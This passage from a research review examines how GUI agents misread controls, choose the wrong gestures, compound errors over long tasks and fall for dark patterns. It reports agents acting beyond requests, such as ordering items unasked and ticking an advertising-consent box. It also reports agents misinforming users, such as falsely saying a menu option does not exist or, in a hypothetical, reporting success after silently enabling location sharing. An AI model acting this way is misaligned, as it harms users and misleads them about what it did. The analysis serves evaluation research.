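| AutoGUI-v2 | Appearance | 54.6% → 42.1% | 70.4% → 63.4% |
| VenusBench-GD | Type or text | 64.3% → 53.9% | 81.6% → 68.9% |

These models score between 3 and 13 percentage points lower when given functional descriptions. The VenusBench-GD gap is the hardest to interpret, because the functional requests may involve harder elements.

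On UI-Vision, some models even did better when elements were described by function than by name. UI-TARS-7B rose from 20.1% to 24.3%. Nayak and colleagues point out that GUI agents are trained on functional descriptions. The choice of elements may also have contributed. The researchers picked out difficult elements using predictions from several models, including UI-TARS, UGround and Aria-UI, and wrote the functional descriptions afterwards. If an element was chosen partly because a model failed to find it by name, that model could do better with a different wording. The smaller UI-TARS and UGround models and Aria-UI did gain the most.

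AutoGUI-v2 provides the best comparison. In its tests, Qwen3-VL-32B found 80.7% of elements when they were described by appearance, 81.9% by intent and 71.1% by function. An intent also describes a purpose, so models can evidently find a control from its purpose when the request is worded as a goal. The lower score for function may therefore be partly due to how the functional descriptions are written.

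In the *AutoGUI-v2* results, Gemini-2.5-Pro found 67.7% of elements from descriptions of their function and 55.5% from descriptions of their appearance, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model did worse with functional descriptions. The researchers used the same model to write the functional descriptions, so it may have had an advantage in understanding them.

These scores no longer reflect the best models. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model scores 77.1% overall on VenusBench-GD, compared with 70.2% for the older UI-Venus-Ground-72B. On UI-Vision, it scores 53.2%, compared with 36.8% for the older model. These totals cover several kinds of request, so functional requests may have improved by more or less than the rest.

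### Understanding or pointing?

A model that points to the wrong place may still be able to predict what the right control does. AutoGUI-v2 therefore has a second test in which the element is already highlighted, and the model has to choose the correct result of clicking it, hovering over it or operating it in another way. The wrong answers include the effects of similar-looking elements and of unrelated ones.

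| Model | Finds the element by function | Finds the element by appearance | Chooses the right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.7% | 55.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 5.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.1% | 80.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |

GPT-5's score of 3.8% reflects trouble with pointing and is almost no evidence of whether it understands functions. It did about as badly when told what the element looked like, and it usually knew the outcome when the element was marked. Qwen3-VL-32B was far better at pointing but somewhat worse at predicting outcomes. A model can therefore find a control from a functional description without fully understanding what the control will do. It may only need to match a few words in the description to a nearby label.

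GPT-5 still got a third of the outcomes wrong. The researchers argue that plausible wrong answers mislead the models, since the models choose these more often than unrelated ones. This holds for Qwen3-VL-8B, which chose the effect of a lookalike element in 27.2% of cases and an unrelated effect in 15.7%. But GPT-5 chose them in 16.9% and 16.6% of cases, so about half of its errors had nothing to do with confusing similar controls.

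Shi and colleagues, who also mark the element before asking about it, conclude that models generally know what individual controls do. Their questions cover common cases such as a speech bubble for a messaging app. AutoGUI-v2 deliberately tests elements that are easy to confuse, which probably explains much of the difference in results. In AutoGUI-v2's examples, Gemini-2.5-Pro handled search bars and close buttons well but failed on the small arrow that collapses a folder.

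A second model can also do the pointing, which helps separate the two abilities. Nayak and colleagues asked older general-purpose models to describe the next action in words, such as "click the file button", and had the grounding model UGround-v1 locate the control. The share of clicks that landed close enough to the right point rose from 4.4% to 26.7% for GPT-4o and from 13.0% to 25.0% for Gemini-1.5-Pro, so poor pointing had hidden many correct choices. The remaining misses don't measure misunderstanding either, because they could be wrong choices by the planning model or mistakes by UGround-v1.

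### Commands from blind users

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on tasks that people wanted done. Eight blind people, who normally use screen readers, gave spoken-style commands to an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 programs, including Word, Excel and OneNote. The agent used GPT-5 during the study, and the researchers later repeated the commands with four other models.

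At each step, the model received a screenshot and the program's accessibility tree. It had to return an action with the target's label, role and coordinates. Four annotators then judged the runs and marked every type of failure that applied.

GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 48.5%, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 43.9%, UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 39.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B at 37.9%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The table shows some of the reasons for GPT-5's 597 incomplete or failed attempts. An attempt can fall into more than one category.

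| What went wrong | Attempts | Share of the 597 |
|---|---|---|
| Action didn't match the controls on the screen | 147 | 24.6% |
| Didn't find a control hidden behind menus or dialogs | 128 | 21.4% |
| Followed a learned procedure instead of the screen | 102 | 17.1% |
| Chose a common default instead of what the user asked for | 68 | 11.4% |

One user asked the agent to insert a comment in Word. The agent followed the route in Microsoft's documentation, through the Review tab, although the command was visible under Home. It understood what the command did but relied on its memory of where the command should be. In another case, a user wanted to protect a document with a password, and the agent looked for "Protect Document" under Home when it was under Review. A general preference for either tab would have worked for only one of these tasks, so the agent had to check the screen.

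The annotators found this kind of error in 8.1% of GPT-5's attempts, compared with an average of 4.6% for the other four models. A model that has learned more about popular programs may also have more chances to misapply that knowledge. Kodandaram and colleagues report that procedures from Word sometimes failed in OneNote. GPT-5's success rate was 53% in Word and 35% in OneNote, while Claude Sonnet's fell less, from 50% to 42%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the commands in the two programs were different.

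In another example, the accessibility tree identified the Layout tab as a "TabButton", but the model's action described it as a different type of control. The model may have misunderstood what the control was, or it may just have filled in the required format incorrectly. The study counts such cases among the 147 actions that didn't match the screen, together with invented control names and wrong coordinates, so it doesn't show how common they are. But the model was given the correct role, so providing this information doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it.

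Agents also missed options that a control could lead to. When a user asked for a 15-by-15 table, agents stopped at the limit of the small grid in the menu instead of opening the dialog for larger tables. In a task about custom margins, the agent told the user that no such option existed. A blind user would find that claim hard to check. Several participants wanted agents to explain menus and settings as well as operate them.

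The success rates apply only to tasks that participants were willing to hand over. Some avoided banking and passwords, or stopped asking for types of tasks that had failed before.

### When the fault lies in the tools

Software between the model and the screen can produce errors that make an agent seem to misunderstand what a control does. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* examines this software in 40 open-source agent programs. The researchers reviewed about 2,000 problem reports and confirmed 99 defects. They then searched the other programs for the same defects, which brought the total to 335.

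In one program, computer_use_ootb, the agent confused taskbar icons with browser launchers. The study attributes this to the grounding tool, which returned the position of a different element from the one requested. Such a tool is often a vision-language model itself. In 38% of the programs, a model converts the screenshot directly into coordinates. The error may therefore come from this second model misreading the icon, in which case replacing the planning model wouldn't help.

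In other cases, the agent more clearly understood the control, and the failure had another cause. One agent typed a WhatsApp message and correctly chose the send button, but its own transparent status window lay on top and received the click. Someone reading the log could think the agent didn't know which button sends a message. In another program, the agent pressed Escape, which was the right key to close a dialog, but a different part of the software treated the keypress as the user's signal to stop and ended the run.

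To locate the fault, a developer can compare records of the target the model named, the position the tool calculated and the element that received the input. If the model named the right target and the screenshot was current, the error came after the model named the target. If the model named the wrong target, the developer still has to check whether the tool had given it a correct picture of the screen.

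The study covers only failures that the researchers traced to tools, so it can't show what share of all agent failures tools cause. Errors in tying a target to a position, the group that includes the taskbar case, occurred in 15 of the 40 programs, though some of those programs may rarely trigger them.

### Missing knowledge and learning by trying

Some functions can't be worked out from a screenshot. UI-TARS failed on one UI-Vision task because it didn't know what the letter "F" stood for in the program. Whether this counts as a hallucination under Jin and colleagues' definition depends on whom the agent is compared with. An expert in that program would have chosen correctly from the same screen, but a general software expert might have had to guess.

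A practical test is to supply the missing fact and repeat the task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B then succeeded in the "View" button case, but GPT-5.4's success rate on desktop tasks barely changed. In the Word comment case, more knowledge of the documented procedure would not have helped, because that procedure had led the agent away from the visible command.

An agent can learn what a control does from manuals or by trying it. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open agents whose training examples draw on program documentation where appearance alone doesn't explain a control's function. *AutoGUI* labels elements automatically by trying them. Its software operates an element on a web page, and a language model compares the page before and after to infer what the element does. If clicking "Contact Us" opens a form, the function is clear. If the change is too vague or seems unrelated,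 the model rejects the example.

*AutoGUI* uses this method to produce data in advance, but an agent could do much the same before starting a task in an unfamiliar program. NorthCUA does something similar during training. When its agents can't solve a task, they explore further and save the procedures that worked, to use in later attempts. The larger NorthCUA models do well on desktop and web tasks, but their training combined exploration with several other methods, so the results don't show how much the agents gained from learning what individual controls do.

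Exploration is safest with actions that are easy to undo, such as opening a menu or hovering over an icon to read its tooltip. Even then, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from one trial. An agent that sees "+" create a folder may expect it to do so everywhere, and an agent that tests "Save" while editing an item hasn't learned what the button does for a new one. The agent should therefore remember the program, screen and state in which it tried the control, along with the result.

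## Do agents choose the right gesture for a control?

An agent that has found the tint slider and knows what it does can still fail to set it to +20 in three ways. It can click the thumb instead of dragging it, so that nothing moves. It can try to drag the thumb but press the mouse button a few pixels to the side and miss it. Or it can drag the thumb properly but let go too late, leaving the tint at +35. Only the first is a wrong choice of gesture, while the other two are errors of position, which an agent could make even if it understood sliders perfectly.

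A click on a slider isn't always wrong, either. Many sliders move the thumb to wherever the user clicks on the track. In a worked example from Ji and colleagues, a volume slider has to go from 45.2% to 77.7%, and the solution is a single "final click point" at the new value. Other sliders move only one step towards a click, or ignore it. A screenshot rarely shows which kind of slider it is, so a logged click doesn't prove that the agent chose the wrong gesture. Judging that also requires knowing where the click landed and how the slider responds.

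### Limits set by the list of actions

An agent can't choose a gesture that its action space leaves out. For example, the common action list that Jin and colleagues use for training has a click, a long press and a directional scroll but no drag. If an agent's standard prompt allowed a swipe or scroll between two points, switching to this list means it can no longer drag a slider's thumb to a chosen value, though it can still try clicking the track.

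Other action lists have different gaps. The phone actions in *SecAgent* include a swipe but no long press, so an agent can't use them to open a menu that appears only when the user holds an icon. *GUI-Libra* (2026) has a long press, but its swipe takes only a direction and an optional starting point, so an agent could push a slider's thumb to the right but couldn't specify where to stop. By contrast, the desktop list in *ANCHOR* (2026) has a drag between two coordinates, a right-click, a double-click and a plain mouse movement, which an agent needs for hovering.

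*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) found that two early web agents, natbot and SeeAct, had trouble with sliders and switches. Li and Waldo attribute this to the agents' inability to drag and hover. That explanation fits sliders better than switches, which normally need only a click.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the available tools matter by testing the same models on the same tasks with four tool setups. Its 2,910 short tasks run on live web pages and cover 97 types of component, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable lists. A program checks whether the component ends up in the requested state. The table gives average success rates for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on two of the hardest groups of tasks.

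| What the agent sees and how it acts | Drag-and-drop and workspace | Continuous precision |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and accessibility tree; names an element | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Screenshot with numbered marks; names an element | 31.8% | 53.9% |
| Screenshot only; gives coordinates | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| Browser-Use, a separate framework with more tools and access to the page's structure | 29.7% | 74.0% |

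Browser-Use had the highest overall success rate for every model that Guan and colleagues ran in it, but it did worst on drag-and-drop. They explain that its actions work on the page's underlying structure and can't reproduce a real drag, such as moving a card across a planning board. GPT-5.4 completed 70% of the drag-and-drop tasks with the accessibility tree, 63% with coordinates and 55% with Browser-Use. The model was the same in each case, so these differences presumably don't come from what it had learned about dragging.

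The choice of actions doesn't explain all the results in the table. Agents did far better at drag-and-drop with the accessibility tree than with numbered marks, although they named elements in both arrangements. Perhaps the tree listed movable elements that the marks left out. Browser-Use's lead in continuous precision may come partly from extra attempts, since it allows up to four actions per turn and the other arrangements allow one.

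### Clicking when the task calls for a drag

A test can measure an agent's choice of gesture only if the agent can both click and drag. *Beyond Clicking* (Liao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice using text selection. It has 5,333 instructions for selecting words, sentences or paragraphs in Word, PowerPoint and PDF readers. Some instructions mention dragging ("Drag to select..."), while in others the agent has to infer it ("Copy the range from...").

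The drag trigger rate is the share of cases in which the agent issues a valid drag. A second rate is the share of those cases in which the drag selects exactly the right text. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases in which the agent selected exactly the right text by dragging.

| Agent | Issued a drag | Exact selection when it dragged | Exact selection by dragging, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
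| Anthropic's computer-use agent | 47.4% | 18.1% | 8.6% |
| The same, told that it must drag | 96.9% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 85.7% | 16.0% | 13.7% |
| The same, told that it must drag | 91.7% | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 84.6% | 20.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.8% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Without a hint in the system prompt, Anthropic's agent usually chose a gesture other than dragging. Adding the hint doubled how often it dragged, so it evidently could drag. The hint also nearly doubled its exact selections, from 8.6% to 16.1% of all cases. But five out of six drags still missed, so inaccurate dragging was a bigger problem for this agent than choosing the wrong gesture.

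Liao and colleagues report that the models mostly clicked when they failed to drag, and that Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so almost blindly when the instruction didn't mention dragging. They left out several other models that never produced a valid drag in preliminary tests. (Some of Qwen's clicks may be unfinished drags, because its drag takes two actions and can begin with a click on the starting point.)

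The trigger rate exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a drag isn't the only way to select text. The agents from Anthropic and OpenAI each completed two of three OSWorld tasks, often by selecting a sentence or paragraph with a triple-click or quadruple-click. Liao and colleagues call these shortcuts unconventional and doubt that they carry over to other programs. They are right that a triple-click can't select an arbitrary range. But an agent that triple-clicks a paragraph has chosen a gesture that selects text, and the trigger rate counts it the same as an agent that clicks once and waits.

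It is also unclear how far these rates apply to sliders. A slider's thumb looks movable, while a line of text has no mark showing where to start a drag. Agents might therefore drag sliders more readily than text. They might instead click sliders more readily, because sliders look like buttons.

Shi and colleagues tested models' knowledge of gestures in a wider range of programs. They showed each model the screen before and after an action and had it pick the type of action from a list of seven on desktop or four on phones, without having to locate anything. OpenAI's o3 was right in 75.98% of cases, Gemini-2.5-Pro in 73.25%, UI-TARS-1.5-7B in 59.11% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 50.60%.

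On desktop, the models often confused clicks, double-clicks and right-clicks. Shi and colleagues point out that these gestures are interchangeable in some programs and strictly separate in others. For example, one click opens a file in some file managers, while others need two. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable guesses, made when more than one gesture could have led from the first screen to the second. Shi and colleagues also note that models, especially small ones, more often get the rarer gestures wrong.

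After identifying the type of action, a model had to choose its details, again from marked options. For a drag, the wrong options reversed the direction, shortened the distance or swapped the start and end. No model chose correctly in more than 46.97% of cases across all types of action. The models were much better at naming a gesture than at specifying how to carry it out, even when they didn't have to produce coordinates.

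### Missing the thumb or the value

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, UI-TARS-1.5-7B has to copy a spreadsheet formula down a column. It correctly explains that it should drag down the small square at the corner of the cell, and it does issue a drag, but it still fails. The researchers attribute the failure to trouble locating the elements. In most spreadsheet programs, a drag that starts inside the cell instead of on the square just selects cells. Someone who saw only the result could conclude that the agent didn't know how to copy a formula.

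*DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) measured how accurately newer models place a drag. Its test includes 250 images of sliders, such as those in media players and photo editors. The model has to return the coordinates of the drag's start and end. It succeeds if the drag starts on the slider's thumb and ends within a 10-by-10-pixel box around the right point. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 57.2% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 45.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.0%.

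The required format removes the choice of gesture, so a model that would have clicked the thumb in a real program has to answer with a drag. These failures are therefore all errors of position. The score combines both ends of the drag, so it doesn't show how often a model missed the thumb and how often it misjudged the value. A drag can also succeed without setting the exact value. On the tint slider, where one pixel is one unit, a box ten pixels wide would accept anything from +15 to +25.

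Range sliders, which have two thumbs, were among the hardest components for Guan and colleagues' agents, even though the agents worked in a live program, where they could look at the result and try again. They set the sliders correctly in only 39.9% of attempts, with up to 20 steps available, while people needed one or two steps. The agents did even worse at resizing table columns (24.4%) and moving the divider between two panes (38.3%).

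Guan and colleagues also used a program to sort 8,864 failed runs by cause. In 20.2% of them, the agent worked on the right slider or meter but kept overshooting and undershooting the value until it ran out of steps. The agent failed to carry out a drag in only 4.3%, and didn't know a component's particular procedure in 9.6%. The program first assumed a cause from the type of component, then adjusted it using the record of the run, so some failures may have been classed as value errors partly because they happened on sliders.

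If the figures are roughly right, the agents had trouble using what the first attempt showed them. On a slider with an even scale, one drag provides enough information to correct the next. Suppose the thumb stood at x₀ with value v₀, and dragging it to x₁ produced v₁. The position for a target value v is then:

x = x₀ + (v − v₀)(x₁ − x₀) / (v₁ − v₀)

If moving the slider's thumb 50 pixels changed the tint from 0 to +40, the thumb has to be 25 pixels from its original position for +20. An agent that keeps overshooting is either not calculating this position or not placing the thumb there. It may also be misreading the current value, which would make this partly an error of appearance.

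Agents also act imprecisely outside specially built pages. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks that users proposed, and errors in fine-grained grounding and action precision were a recurring kind of failure.

### Finding a slider but not the right point on it

FineState-Bench, by Ji and colleagues, tests separately whether an agent can find a control and whether it can find the point that sets it. Its 2,209 cases cover 23 types of component, with 810 from desktop programs, 701 from websites and 698 from phones. Sliders are the most common type, with 291 cases. In each case, the agent gives one point on the screen to locate the control and another to set it. The researchers check the first against a box around the whole control and the second against a box around the part that operates it.

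UGround-7B, a small open grounding model, did best, finding the control in 53.0% of cases and the operative part in 22.8%. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 36.4% and 10.0%. The gap between the two rates varies greatly between components. The table gives results for four models, with the share of controls found before the share of operative parts in each cell.

| Model | Slider | Seek bar in a media player | Stepper (plus and minus buttons) |
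|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 82.1% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 0.0% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 54.7% / 11.6% | 68.8% / 0.0% | 80.0% / 70.0% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 49.5% / 2.1% | 62.5% / 0.0% | 76.7% / 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% / 4.2% | 18.8% / 0.0% | 16.7% / 0.0% |

UGround-7B could point to a stepper's plus button but apparently not to the right place on a slider. The plus button is a visible object that a model trained to find buttons can point to. The right place on a slider is usually an unmarked spot on the track, so the agent has to work it out from the scale.

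The instructions to the models may also have lowered the slider scores. The researchers prompt the models for the "first interaction point" but score drags by the point of release. An agent that planned to drag a slider could follow the prompt literally, give the thumb's current position and be marked wrong. UGround-7B's combination of 82.1% and 0.0% is consistent with a model that always points to the thumb, whether because of the prompt or because it was trained to point to visible elements.

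The figures for single components are less reliable than the overall ones. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 95 sliders, 30 steppers and only 16 seek bars, so they probably cover just part of the benchmark. With 16 cases, a model with a true success rate of 17% would have about a 5% chance of scoring zero. Seven types of component, including dropdowns and date pickers, show 0.0% for every model even on finding the control. Missing data or a scoring fault seems more likely than a real weakness, since Gemini-2.5-Flash found 93.3% of tabs in the same table. Ji and colleagues, however, interpret the zeros for dropdowns, date pickers and similar controls as a persistent weakness.

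Drawing the boxes takes some judgement. When two people annotated the same 200 cases, their boxes had a median overlap of 83.5% for whole controls but only 68.0% for operative parts. On a slider, where the operative part may be a few pixels wide, this disagreement could decide whether a point counts as a hit.

To find out what limited the agents, Ji and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash two kinds of help, both of which the model had produced itself in separate steps. One was a description of the control's function, visible state and position relative to nearby elements. The other was a location hint, a predicted box around the place to operate. The table shows how often the model then chose a point that gave the exact setting.

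| Help given | Mobile | Web | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Description | 17.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| Location hint | 26.1% | 24.7% | 13.1% |
| Both | 29.8% | 27.2% | 15.4% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that most of the recoverable errors are errors in locating where to operate, and that perception matters less. The location hint helped far more than the description, but the standard prompt already included the component's name, current state and target state, so the description added little new information. The result therefore doesn't show that agents rarely misread a control's state or function when they have to work these out themselves.

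The location hint reveals much of the answer, because a model could return the centre of the box. Even so, Gemini-2.5-Flash with both kinds of help failed in at least 70% of cases on every platform. Either many of the boxes were wrong or the model didn't follow them. Still, a model could improve its own results by predicting a box before choosing a point, without any outside information.

The agent only returns points, so these results don't show which gesture it would choose. Dragging the tint slider's thumb to x = 1020 would score the same as clicking the track there, even if the slider ignores clicks on its track. The image is also static, so the researchers take the resulting state from their annotations. For six of the eight models, the average rates for hitting the operative part and for reaching the exact state match to the decimal.

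### How rare other gestures are in the data

Most of the actions in agents' training data are clicks. *HiconAgent* (2025) reports that AMEX, a collection of recorded tasks from 110 Android apps, consists of 64.11% clicks, 19.71% scrolls and 6.25% typing, by share of actions. In one of its test sets, nine of roughly 10,000 actions (0.09%) are long presses, and in another test set the share is 0.36%. The general training data in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) also consist mainly of clicks, with substantial shares of swipes and typing.

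The imbalance is even greater in grounding data. Bout and colleagues compare OS-Atlas's dataset of more than 13 million click targets with two earlier dragging datasets, which contain 161,000 text selections and 20,000 recorded movements. That is about 70 click targets for every drag. Jin and colleagues label all 3,000 of their grounding samples, a third of their training data, as clicks, so the agent would learn to click any slider in those samples.

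Having few examples of a gesture in a test set can also hide the resulting weakness. An agent that never long-presses would lose at most 0.09 percentage points on the first of those test sets, too little to notice in an overall score. Tests can also leave out some gestures altogether. Nayak and colleagues found that models could predict few types of action, because they were trained on a restricted set, and limited their own test to clicking, moving, dragging, typing and key combinations.

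Clicks are common partly because people and agents need them more than any other gesture. In *EntWorld* (2026), a test on business software, 74.5% of the actions in recorded runs were clicks and 1.0% were hovers, with no drags listed. But those tasks involve looking up information, which seldom requires moving anything. Bout and colleagues count 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks (13.9%) as needing at least one drag, 18 of them in spreadsheets. The count depends on what "needing" means, since a user can often type a range of cells instead of dragging across it. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the share is 82.8%, mostly because opening an app takes a swipe. An agent can do that with a directional scroll, which is little evidence that it could set a slider.

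The evidence is mixed on whether these proportions cause the click habit. Jedi-3B, a grounding model trained mainly on clicks, issued a drag in 94.1% of Liao and colleagues' cases, while the larger Jedi-7B did so in 77.5%. When the researchers trained both models on text drags, adding some of the old click data made their drags more accurate. For the smaller model, exact selections rose from 34.7% to 38.1%. The researchers suggest that clicks and drags both depend on placing a point precisely, so training on one improves the other. With larger amounts of click data, however, the 7B model learned to drag less well.

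## What harm can these errors do?

An agent that clicks on empty space usually does no harm, because nothing changes and the agent can try again. But suppose a user asks an agent to make sure an app isn't sharing their location. Sharing is already off, but the agent misreads the switch and taps it. The app starts sharing the location and shows no error message, because the tap worked as designed. The agent then reports that it has finished, and the user may not find out for weeks. This mistake is realistic, since one small agent in Wu and colleagues' test reversed more than a quarter of the switches that were already set correctly.

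The harm from an attribute error depends largely on whether the result looks wrong and whether anyone can undo it. Clicking a slider's thumb does nothing, but a badly aimed click can land on "Delete". In Bu and colleagues' tests, agents recovered somewhat more often from choosing a wrong element than from a grounding failure, but much less often from a wrong parameter, such as a wrong value. This is possibly because a wrong element often opens an unexpected menu, which appears in the next screenshot, while a wrong value in a form looks like any other value.

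### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose an agent makes an error in a share p of its steps, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The chance that all n steps are right is:

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error probability of p = 0.02 per step and n = 50 steps, the chance of a flawless run is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. The agent makes only one error per task on average, but errors still spoil 64% of the tasks. Over 250 steps, the chance of a flawless run falls to 0.6%.

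If the agent notices a share d of its errors and can undo a share u of those, the chance of finishing without a lasting error becomes:

P = (1 − p(1 − du))ⁿ

The table uses invented values for d and u, with p still at 2%.

| Errors noticed | Noticed errors that the agent can undo | No lasting error in 50 steps | No lasting error in 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% | 0.6% |
| 30% | All | 49% | 3% |
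| 90% | All | 90% | 61% |
| 90% | Half | 58% | 6% |

An agent whose errors are mostly missed clicks might resemble the third row, and one that mostly misreads switches the second. Both make equally many errors, but the first finishes 50 steps cleanly almost twice as often. (The formula leaves out the extra steps needed for corrections. With about one error per 50 steps, they make little difference.)

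Some errors are permanent, such as sending a message to the wrong person. If an agent makes an error in 2% of its steps and one error in ten is permanent, it makes a permanent error in 0.2% of its steps. The chance of at least one in a 50-step task is then 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. Someone who gave the agent one such task a day could expect a permanent error roughly every ten or eleven days.

An error rate of 2% is probably an overestimate for the best current models, given the rough estimate of 0.35% for Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0.

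The assumption of independence matters even more. An agent that doesn't recognize a certain icon will get it wrong every time. Suppose all the errors occur in a tenth of the programs, where the agent errs in 20% of its steps. The average error rate is still 2%, but about 90% of 50-step tasks now succeed instead of 36%. Almost every task in those error-prone programs fails, however. Checking may not help much there either, because an agent that misread a switch before tapping it may misread it again afterwards.

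### What users have reported

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies what goes wrong in practice. The researchers searched Reddit for posts about agents, using words such as "mistake" and "fault", and kept 221 of 1,850 posts. They also interviewed 14 people who had used agents such as OpenAI's Operator.

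Many complaints were about wasted time and money. One agent took more than two hours on a task the user could have done in three minutes. Another ordered two items without telling the user. A third chose flights on the 18th and 27th when asked about the 19th and 26th. The most serious harms, such as erased hard drives and stolen passwords, were mostly fears rather than experiences. Privacy worries were mainly about how much agents can access and record, which is a problem even if an agent reads every control correctly.

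Three of the accounts could involve misread elements:

- An agent told to open the Edge browser repeatedly launched Feishu, a workplace app that looks similar. This was probably an error of appearance.
- In a car's settings, which used icons without text, an agent didn't recognize the symbol for a heated seat and couldn't tell the driver's seat from the passenger's. The interviewee worried that a wrong click in such a system might unlock the car.
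- An agent clicked something that stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. It may have misjudged what the control did, or it may have been aiming at something else.

The wrong flight dates are each one day off, so the agent could have misread the calendar or clicked the neighbouring day.

None of these incidents can be traced with certainty to an attribute error, because the accounts don't include the screenshot, the agent's reasoning and the exact action. Some stories may also be second-hand. Two posts describe an agent that left "our coding demo" to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park, which sounds more like a developer's anecdote than a user's experience. The study helps identify the kinds of harm people notice, but not how common they are, because the researchers searched for failures. Harm that users never discovered, such as a changed setting, would also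 go unreported.

### Interfaces designed to mislead

Some interfaces, known as dark patterns, deceive people on purpose, and several kinds exploit the same weaknesses that cause attribute errors. An advertisement drawn as a button makes users expect the wrong result from a click, much like Gaver's false affordances. A pre-ticked box misleads users who don't check its state, and a confusingly worded question obscures what "Yes" means. Attackers can also build pages specifically to mislead agents, sometimes with hidden instructions, but obeying those is a different problem from misreading a control.

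*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people by inserting nine kinds of dark pattern into 55 live shopping, travel and media sites. In one of the 313 tasks, a pizza site had a fake "Start building your pizza" button marked "Sponsored". Twenty-nine people took part without knowing the study's purpose, and 25 of them believed that the designs came from the sites. The participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

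The table shows how often people and agents avoided five of the designs. Browser Use gives a model the page's structure as well as screenshots, while the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic saw only screenshots.

| Design | People | Browser Use, three models | Screenshot-only, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 93.1–100% | 65.5% (both) |
| Advertisement disguised as a control | 60.0% | 45.2–69.0% | 83.9% (both) |
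| Trick wording | 46.7% | 42.9–52.3% | 34.1–44.1% |
| Option selected in advance | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% | 18.8–24.1% |
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3–8.6% | 9.4–14.7% |

Guo and colleagues traced some of the disguised-advertisement failures to how Browser Use marks elements. On the Starbucks site, Browser Use drew a box around a fake checkout button but left the word "Advertisement" outside it, so the model may have treated the button as genuine. The boxes helped with pop-ups by marking close buttons that were hard to see.

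Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 46.7% of the disguised advertisements when run in Browser Use and 83.9% in Anthropic's screenshot-only agent. This fits the explanation, since both agents used the same model. However, each agent was tested on only about 30 cases per design, and no difference between agents on a single design remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The low scores for hidden information are partly due to how failure was defined. An agent failed if it never clicked a line such as "See extra fee of the product", even though an agent asked only to put an item in the cart could complete its task without clicking it.

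### Seeing a ticked box and leaving it

An agent may also leave a preselected option alone because it sees no reason to change it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, examined agents' written reasoning to distinguish this from misreading. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and tested six agents on them. On a page with a preselected box for sharing information, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed the tick and left it. One explained that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one." This agent had read the state correctly but did not treat the user's privacy as part of the task.

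GPT-4o's mistake on another page was closer to a functional error. Its task was to subscribe to a video creator, but it also ticked a box agreeing to personalized advertising because it took the wording to mean that this was required. Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user on both pages. There was only one task per design, so these examples show how agents fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

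A person watching the agent may not notice the problem either. When Tang and colleagues had 22 people supervise recordings of Operator, the participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they did the tasks themselves. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent chose. Participants still avoided more dark patterns overall when supervising than when doing the tasks themselves, often by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected.

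Agents can also accept cookies without misreading the consent banner. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each accepted all cookies in 10 out of 10 trials on a banner they could have ignored, while GPT-4o never did. When a banner blocked the page, GPT-4o accepted in 8 trials and the other two in all 10. None of the models accepted a third banner, which used sensational language and contradictory claims. They could evidently recognize crude manipulation, yet on the ordinary banners they never opened the detailed settings, where they could have refused. "Accept All" does what its label says, so the agents more likely took the shortest route past the banner than misread it.

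### Are more capable agents harder to deceive?

In some tests, weak agents look safe because they rarely get far enough in a task to be deceived. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 200 tasks with deceptive elements such as fake links and overlays that imitate the next step.

| Agent | Completed the task | Clicked a deceptive element | Deceptive clicks as a share of both outcomes |
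|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 43.5% | 23.5% | 35% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.5% | 4.0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.5% | 2.0% | 24% |

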